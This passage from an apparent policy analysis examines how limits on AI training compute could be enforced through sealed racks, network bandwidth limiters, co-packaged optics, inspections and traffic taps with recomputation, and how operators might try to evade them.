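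Racks would be much easier to register than chips. NVIDIA is helping to build a Japanese data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks. It also estimates that a 100 MW site can run 40,000 of these GPUs, or about 556 racks. That is about 180 kW per rack, including the site's other equipment, so an operator could not easily run many racks in an ordinary office building. Racks can still be smuggled despite their size, as the GB300 rack in China shows.

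A verifier could also seal the rack physically. Lucid suggests custom server enclosures, cameras and random inspections, but has not worked out a full security plan. If the operator disconnected the scale-out network, an enclosure around a whole rack would need openings for little more than power, coolant and one limited network cable.

### Repairs and replacement trays

A sealed rack would be awkward to repair. In NVIDIA's previous generation, assembling a compute tray took about 100 minutes. StorageReview reports that the new design makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster, which implies that assembly takes less than six minutes. If an inspector had to attend every repair, waiting for the inspector would take far longer than the work.

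A licence tied to an exact list of parts would have the same problem. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs contains 25,000 compute trays. If one tray in 50 needed replacing each year, the regulator would have to approve about ten replacements a week for that cluster alone.

One solution is to let racks run with some parts broken until a scheduled visit. Losing one of a rack's 18 compute trays reduces its computing power by less than 6%. NVIDIA's NVLink switch trays already allow maintenance without stopping the rack. In AMD's rack, each GPU has 18 independent connections spread over separate switch trays, so a job can continue when one path fails. Monthly visits might therefore be tolerable for inference, though less so for a business that needs every GPU.

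Easy swaps also help an operator who wants to cheat. A technician could move licensed trays into an unlicensed rack. A manufacturer could make this harder by activating a replacement tray only after receiving the old one. A technician could also carry training updates to another rack on a tray's storage drives. To prevent this, inspectors would have to erase or keep the drives of any tray that leaves a sealed rack.

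### Links to other racks

A rack can pass every attestation check while being one of 1,400 racks training the same model. By NVIDIA's figures, the network cards and DPUs in one Vera Rubin rack can send 129.6 Tb/s out of the rack, about 130,000 times the 1 Gb/s that Lucid's cap would allow. Attesting the rack limits training only if the attestation report covers these cards and something restricts them.

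The simplest restriction would be to sell racks for standalone use, without scale-out cards, but NVIDIA's newest inference systems need a fast connection between racks. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq LPUs, chips with a small amount of extremely fast memory, to work alongside its GPU racks. Patel and colleagues explain that when a model writes an answer, the GPUs handle attention, the calculation that refers back to earlier text, in each layer and send intermediate data over Ethernet to the LPUs. The LPUs run the experts and send the results back. NVIDIA projects that this arrangement can deliver up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters.

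A limit of one sealed rack would rule this out. An LPU rack has 256 chips with 500 MB of memory each, or 128 GB, so a trillion-parameter model would need four to eight racks to hold all its parameters in this memory, depending on the precision. The regulator could instead treat a GPU rack and its LPU racks as one pod and put the limiter around it. That would preserve fast inference, but the boundary would be larger and harder to inspect than a single rack.

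### How much training fits inside one unit?

Suppose that a seal or licence works perfectly and no training data leaves the unit. The operator can still train a model inside it. The time this takes is

time = C / (n × R),

where C is the number of operations in the training run, R is the useful speed of 72 GPUs in operations per second, and n is the number of such groups in one scale-up domain. A scale-up domain is the set of all chips that share one scale-up network.

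In Lucid's calculation, R is 2.88 × 10¹⁷. At that speed, one rack performs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

Lucid's figure for rack speed is about twice what a Blackwell rack can realistically reach, because it includes the speedup from NVIDIA's shortcut for matrices that are half zeros. But the figure is too low for the current rack, Vera Rubin. NVIDIA lists Vera Rubin at 1,260 PFLOP/s in 8-bit training without the shortcut. Lucid assumes a rack reaches 40% of its listed speed, which would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

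| GPUs in one domain | 10²⁵ operations, Lucid's speed | 10²⁷ operations, Lucid's speed | 10²⁵ operations, Rubin speed | 10²⁷ operations, Rubin speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.1 years | 110 years | 230 days | 63 years |
| 144 | 200 days | 55 years | 115 days | 31 years |
| 576 | 50 days | 14 years | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,152 | 25 days | 7 years | 14 days | 4 years |

Lucid uses 10²⁷ operations as its example of a frontier run, so a limit of one 72-GPU rack would be very strict if it held. Training precision also matters a lot. At 16 bits, Vera Rubin's listed speed is only 288 PFLOP/s, and one rack would take about 2.8 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

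A single rack can already train smaller models. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek achieved about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, far less than the 40% assumed in the table. At 17%, one Vera Rubin rack would need about six months to repeat the run. The model would also fit in the rack's GPU memory, since training it takes 5 to 11 TB at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter and the GPUs have 20.7 TB. A buyer with one sealed rack could therefore train a model that was close to the frontier two years ago, without sending any training data outside the rack.

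### Why "one rack" is a moving limit

NVIDIA plans much larger domains. The Decoder reports that the next generation, Rubin Ultra, will come in domains of 72, 144 or 576 GPUs. The 144-GPU domain would fit in one rack of a new, denser design called Kyber, while the 576-GPU domain would fill eight racks of the current type. Patel and colleagues expect the generation after Rubin Ultra, Feynman, to connect eight Kyber racks into a domain of 1,152 GPUs.

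A domain of 576 GPUs as fast as Rubin could finish 10²⁵ operations in a month. It could also train much larger models, because eight Vera Rubin racks have up to 598 TB of memory, including the CPUs' memory. That is enough for a complete copy of Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter model, so Lucid's pipeline calculation would no longer apply, as with Huawei's planned Atlas 960. A 10²⁷-operation run would still take one domain eight years. To finish sooner, the operator would have to combine many domains, but could do so with low-communication training.

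NVIDIA may take longer than planned to build these systems. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028 (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*). Connecting Kyber's 144 GPUs with copper would take more than 20,000 cables, so the rack uses a 78-layer circuit board instead, which manufacturers were struggling to make. SemiAnalysis also expected the 576-GPU system to be late or to ship only in small numbers. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay and said its plans had not changed.

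Even if SemiAnalysis is right, a regulator cannot count on scale-up domains staying small. NVIDIA has already built a working prototype of the 576-GPU system from older chips, according to The Decoder. Huawei's supernodes have at least 384 chips, and one of Google's current training pods has 9,600. At a tenth of its listed peak speed, that pod could perform 10²⁷ operations in 2.6 years. A limit of one scale-up domain per training run would restrict a company with NVIDIA racks far more than a company with Google's chips.

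How much compute a limit allows also depends on how the rule is worded. A limit of one rack allows more when a manufacturer fits 144 GPUs into a cabinet that used to hold 72, and a limit of 72 GPUs allows more when each GPU gets faster. Vera Rubin's 72 GPUs have 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of Blackwell's. The amount of hardware counted as one GPU can also change. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA had cancelled a version of Rubin Ultra with four computing dies and kept one with two, which has about half the performance. A rule that counted GPUs would have treated the two versions as equal.

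A threshold in operations per second, like the one in the FlexHEG interim report, avoids these problems. At Lucid's example speed, it would permit one rack today and perhaps only part of a rack in a few years. A limit smaller than one rack would be hard to combine with sealed racks, since few buyers would want a rack in which half the GPUs have to stay off. Manufacturers would need to offer smaller units.

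### How co-packaged optics work

Domains that span many racks need optical fibre, as Huawei's does. In most of today's networks, a removable module at the front of the switch converts the electrical signal to light. The signal loses about 22 decibels crossing the circuit board to the module, so less than 1% of its power arrives. The module cleans up the weakened signal with its own processor, then uses it to control a laser's light.

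With co-packaged optics, a small optical engine sits next to the switch chip in the same package. The short electrical path reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives. The engine doesn't need the extra processor, and the fibre plugs directly into the switch. In NVIDIA's version, the lasers sit outside the package in replaceable units and supply steady light, which the optical engine turns into a signal.

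NVIDIA states that co-packaged optics cut power from 25 W to 5 W per port, though its technical blog gives a more cautious figure of 9 W. A network with two or three tiers has three to five switch ports for every endpoint, so saving 20 W per port would save 2.4 to 4 MW across 40,000 GPUs with one connection each. With two connections per GPU, the saving would double, to up to 8% of a 100 MW site's power. NVIDIA also expects fewer failures, because removable modules often interrupt training.

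These switches went into large-scale use in 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* that the cloud company Lambda has used them to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. NVIDIA and Lambda describe this as the first large deployment running customers' work.

| Product | What it connects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics | Racks, by InfiniBand | In use at Lambda |
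| NVIDIA Spectrum-X Photonics | Racks, by Ethernet | In full production; CoreWeave, Meta, Microsoft and others are early customers |
| Broadcom Bailly | Racks, by Ethernet | Limited shipments, as of mid-2026 |
| NVIDIA's optical NVLink switch | Racks within one scale-up domain | Prototype |
| Lightmatter's switch and processor trays | Chips within one scale-up domain | On show at an industry summit |

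Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s switch uses up to 70% less power than removable modules, and Meta has tested it in its data centers, according to 许 in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*. The American start-up Lightmatter has put its optics in both a processor tray and a switch tray (Photonics Online, *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server*, 2026).

Co-packaged optics are still in short supply. In June, *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026) reported concern that inconsistent manufacturing could delay the technology. The market researcher TrendForce found that only a few suppliers could mass-produce optical engines and expects sales to grow mainly in 2027 and 2028.

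### Losing the removable module

Published work on co-packaged optics mostly concerns power and reliability, so the technology's effects on compute limits have to be inferred. One effect is that inspectors lose a convenient part to examine, the pluggable module at each end of an optical link. All of the link's traffic passes through these modules, so an inspector could count them to estimate how many fast connections a cluster has, and a manufacturer could in principle build a speed limit into them. NVIDIA says each Spectrum-X Photonics switch replaces 64 modules.

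For now, co-packaged optics causes only a small loss of control. It replaces the removable modules in the switch, but the server at the other end of the cable usually still has them. NVIDIA has demonstrated its InfiniBand photonics switch with racks that use removable modules, and Counterpoint Research (*From Blackwell to Feynman*, 2026) expects Vera Rubin's network cards to use a simpler kind of removable module. The fibre also remains accessible. A limiter on the cable that leaves a pod works the same way whatever converts the signal to light, and an optical splitter can still copy traffic for a network tap if enough light remains.

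The separate lasers add a new physical control. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* describes NVIDIA's InfiniBand model as having 144 fibre connectors and 18 laser units that each serve eight ports. Removing one unit should therefore turn off eight ports, and the switch's software could not turn them back on. A verifier could seal the empty slot, but an operator could restore the ports by breaking the seal and inserting a spare laser unit.

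### More control for whoever makes the package

An operator can usually buy optical modules from several companies and replace them at will. With co-packaged optics, the company that designs the switch also chooses the optics, and the operator cannot replace them separately. If that company built a speed limit or a licence check into the package, the operator could not remove it by changing a module.

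Few companies can make these packages. NVIDIA names TSMC, SPIL, Lumentum and Foxconn as its manufacturing partners for Spectrum-X Photonics, and TSMC's packaging process combines the optics with the switch chip. Counterpoint Research concludes that NVIDIA controls the whole system, from the GPU and switch to the software and optical engine. TrendForce expects more companies to bring these steps under their own control. A regulator that wanted new equipment to include a compute limit would therefore deal with fewer companies, and most of the leading ones are American or Taiwanese.

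But buyers can still avoid co-packaged optics. NVIDIA also sells a 144-port InfiniBand switch with removable modules, and old switches keep working. Open standards could also weaken the designers' control. NVIDIA helped found a group that is standardising optical parts, partly so that it can buy from other suppliers when its own run short. Counterpoint expects NVLink itself to remain proprietary, so NVIDIA would still control how its chips communicate even if another company made the optics. These designers' control would not extend to Huawei, which is developing its own optical units for the Atlas 960.

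### Fast links beyond the rack

The larger effect comes from extending NVLink beyond a single rack. NVLink cables in a Vera Rubin NVL72 never leave the cabinet, so an inspector can assume that every fibre coming out belongs to the slower scale-out or front-end network. In a 576-GPU domain, some of the fibres leaving a rack carry NVLink. An inspector would have to find out what each one connects to, and a limiter on the network cards would miss the fastest traffic.

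Operators might also be able to upgrade existing racks. Counterpoint describes the optical NVLink switch as a special version of the ordinary switch tray. If the two are interchangeable, an operator could turn eight separate racks into one domain by replacing their switch trays and adding a second layer of switches. The operator would also need NVIDIA's software, so NVIDIA could refuse to support the change. A licence for a standalone rack should therefore name the type of switch tray as well as the GPUs.

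The boundary would become weaker still if GPUs had optics in their own packages. Counterpoint expects this with Feynman, due in 2028, and estimates that domains could eventually reach 2,304 GPUs. Patel and colleagues think Feynman will probably keep copper inside the rack and use optics only between racks. If Counterpoint is right, a GPU's fastest ports could connect directly outside the rack, without a network card and perhaps without a switch tray in between. The limit would then have to be in the GPU or on the fibres. Counterpoint expects the first designs to keep the lasers outside the package, so a cruder option might be to sell racks for standalone use without the laser units for their outward-facing ports.

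## How could an outsider check that a network limit holds?

To rely on a network limit, a verifier has to confirm that it knows about every link out of the pod and that the limit on each link works. One hidden 800 Gb/s cable can carry 800 times as much as a 1 Gb/s cap allows, and a complete list of cables doesn't help much if the operator can secretly raise the cap.

### The operator's own readings

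The July 2026 prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin cannot confirm either point, because its monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The program also monitors only the ports the server reports, so it would miss any link the operator left off the list. Signed readings would be harder to falsify but would not reveal a missing link.

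Readings from software may still be useful within one country. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install the software in a couple of person-weeks, and companies could adopt it voluntarily before any law requires it. A company that falsified its readings could face legal penalties if an employee reported it. A rival government cannot impose those penalties on the operator, so it would need to examine the hardware.

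### Finding hidden links

Inspectors would not have to open every server to find out whether an operator has added undeclared links. Suppose an operator has put a hidden link in one tray of every NVIDIA rack. Each rack has 18 trays of GPUs, so a fraction p = 1/18 of all trays contains one. If inspectors open k trays at random, their chance of finding at least one hidden link is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If every rack has a hidden link, inspectors who open 53 trays have a 95% chance of finding one, however large the data center is. If only a tenth of the racks had one, they would need to open about 540 trays for the same chance. Both figures assume that inspectors would recognise the part and that nobody can alter the trays before the inspectors arrive. Cameras and seals are meant to prevent such changes between visits.

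Inspectors could also steal secrets or damage equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear arms control has dealt with this for decades by having the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times. It adds that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

Scher and Thiergart propose metal shielding, which would block radio links. Cankaya and colleagues warn that other physical channels exist and are hard to rule out because the operator controls the building. But slow channels matter less for a network limit than for protecting secrets, because joint training has to move gigabytes.

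Hiding links in hundreds of racks would also take many technicians, any of whom might reveal them. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside technical checks, although they expect the programmes and interviews to become less effective as AI reduces the number of people involved.

None of these checks covers a pod the verifier doesn't know about. For such pods, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

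### Trusting the limiter

An inspector could test a limiter by sending data faster than the cap and measuring how much gets through. A successful test shows only that the device worked that day, so someone would have to seal it afterwards.

Each side may also fear that the other has tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open-source design. The operator would watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The verifier would put them in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect some of the cases. Lucid Computing adds that independent organisations could mediate the design work and that parts could come from several suppliers. If the two sides still cannot agree on one device, each can place its own on the same cable.

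The verifier also has to make sure that nobody swaps in faster parts before delivery. Scher and Thiergart would monitor the supply chain for approved cables and network equipment. Classified government networks provide some precedent. Cankaya describes a German network card whose maker programs the main chip in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, which makes it harder for the factory to hide a useful flaw.

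| Safeguard | Established use | Status for AI network limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanied inspections | Nuclear arms control | Proposed |
| Cameras and seals | Nuclear sites | Proposed |
| Tamper-detecting enclosures | Small security processors | Proposed for servers |
| Radio shielding | Secure rooms and laboratories | Proposed for pods |
| Supply-chain checks | Equipment for classified networks | Proposed |
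| Bandwidth limiters | Ordinary networks | Prototypes |
| Limiters from both sides in series | None known | Proposed |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges | Parts tested |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists tamper-detecting bandwidth monitors among the devices that could be added to existing hardware. It also reports deep disagreement about whether hardware-based verification can work between states. Optimists expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. A limiter should be among the easier devices to build because it only has to measure and restrict the volume of traffic, but it still depends on inspections and seals.

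### Recording traffic as well as limiting it

A network tap would let the verifier check the content of the traffic as well as its volume. The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose send the verifier only short fingerprints of the data. A secure facility would check a random sample of these by rerunning the declared model on the original prompts, which the operator stores, and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones.

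If the answers differ, the operator may have used another model or hidden other data in the traffic. The formula for inspecting trays applies here too. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Because the operator can monitor what the tap sends, it can recalculate each fingerprint and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

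Similar taps are well established in finance. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange uses dozens of them to keep precisely timed records, even though some traders have reason to hide what they do. AI clusters are harder to monitor this way because their internal links are very fast. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes 2026 tests of the fingerprinting step at 400 Gb/s. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were much smaller. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 Gb/s. Amodo estimates that its approach would require a server on every link, which would take a lot of space.

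The methods that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key. This conflicts with the design by Cankaya and colleagues, because an operator without the key cannot recalculate the fingerprints. The one tested method that needs no key kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

### What each method reveals and proves

Recomputation is much more intrusive than a limiter, which reveals little beyond how busy a pod is. The verifier receives only fingerprints, but the secure facility needs the model, the operator's software and real users' prompts. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and protect the facility's computers while the operator controls what data and which people may leave. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the calculations on several different kinds of isolated machine, so that one compromised machine could not determine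 the result.

Recomputation can prove more than a network limiter can. A limiter can show that pods exchanged too little data for fast joint training, but not which model a pod serves or whether the pod is training a small model by itself. With recomputation, a verifier could check that an operator serves only approved models. If the verified work also accounts for nearly all of a pod's computing time, little time is left for secret training.

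Recomputation would also greatly reduce how much data an operator could hide. Rounding can make two runs of the same model differ slightly, so the check has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 busy GPUs could send out at most about 40 Mb/s this way. That is about 14 kb/s for a pod of 72, or roughly 1/70,000 of what a 1 Gb/s cap allows. At that rate, the 1.6 GB LoRA update from the earlier example would take ten days to leave a pod instead of 13 seconds.

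This comparison assumes a tap around every pod. Cankaya and colleagues place theirs at the edge of the data center, where a tap could catch only the results of joint training on their way out. Baker and colleagues also consider taps inside the cluster, but say nobody has yet worked out how to tell from the recorded traffic whether the chips ran only the declared program. The encrypted links that could restrict chips to approved peers would also make the traffic unreadable to a tap unless the operator shared the keys.

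| | Limiter | Tap with recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | Traffic volume | Fingerprints and times |
| What the secure facility needs | No facility needed | Model, software and sampled user data |
| What a successful check shows | Pods could not exchange much data | Sampled answers came from the declared model |
| Training inside one pod | Not detected | Detectable if computing time is also checked |
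| Encrypted traffic | No difficulty | Requires keys |

Lucid treats the limiter as a first phase because it uses mature equipment and would not require developers to make their models' answers exactly repeatable or agree on who may handle their secrets. Recomputation would come later and cover what the limiter misses, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod.

Starting with a limiter would also make the later taps cheaper. If each pod can send out at most 1 Gb/s, one server like the one Amodo tested could in principle fingerprint the outgoing traffic of 400 pods. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need about four such servers for outgoing traffic, instead of one on every fast link. The operator would have to store each pod's outgoing traffic, up to 10.8 TB a day, for as long as the verifier might request it, though pods that handle only text would produce far less.

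### The burden on lawful use

Supervised model loading weakens the limiter's privacy advantage, because a trusted server that examines each model would have access to the developer's most valuable secret. Comparing only the model's fingerprint with an approved list would reveal less. Suitable hardware for one-way loading already exists. Cankaya lists commercial taps with links that physically carry data in only one direction.

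Under a strict cap, ordinary serving software would also need changes. Many services send each token of an answer separately, with about 250 bytes of formatting added. Using DeepSeek's published speeds, Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs would produce about 0.77 Gb/s of such traffic. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would send almost 400 times as much data as Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap allows. The operator could avoid this by adding the formatting outside the pod, where Lucid would also run an AI agent's tools.

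The limiter also has to be reliable, because it sits on the pod's only connection to users. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs could earn about $100,000 a day from inference. At that rate, a failed limiter on a 72-GPU pod would cost about $28,000 a day, so operators would want a spare that the verifier had already approved.

A network limit would disrupt research and scientific computing the most. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant share of their chips for experiments, whose traffic may not resemble ordinary training or inference. They did not test such experiments or non-AI work such as weather simulation. A simulation could run normally if it fits in one pod, but not if it needs thousands of closely connected chips.

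A site could set aside a small unrestricted area for such work and supervise it more closely. At the speed Lucid assumes, ten connected racks would need about 11 years for a frontier run of 10²⁷ operations, but 40 days for a run of 10²⁵. Whether that is acceptable depends on which models the limit is meant to prevent.

### Undoing the limit

A limit in networking equipment is easy to reverse, so countries may accept it more readily but can also abandon it more easily. Inspectors and cameras would probably reveal an open violation quickly, but the other side might not have long to respond. At Lucid's assumed speed, 100,000 reconnected GPUs could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. With NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, it would take less than three weeks.

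The physical form of the limit determines how much extra warning there is. An operator could change a network switch from slow to fast in moments, but reconnecting 1,400 racks whose network cards and cables are missing would take much longer. The parties could therefore remove this equipment and store it under joint seal or in a third country. The operator could try to buy replacements, but an order of that size might attract attention. Storing the equipment elsewhere would also slow a lawful return to large training runs, so governments would have to decide in advance how much delay to accept.
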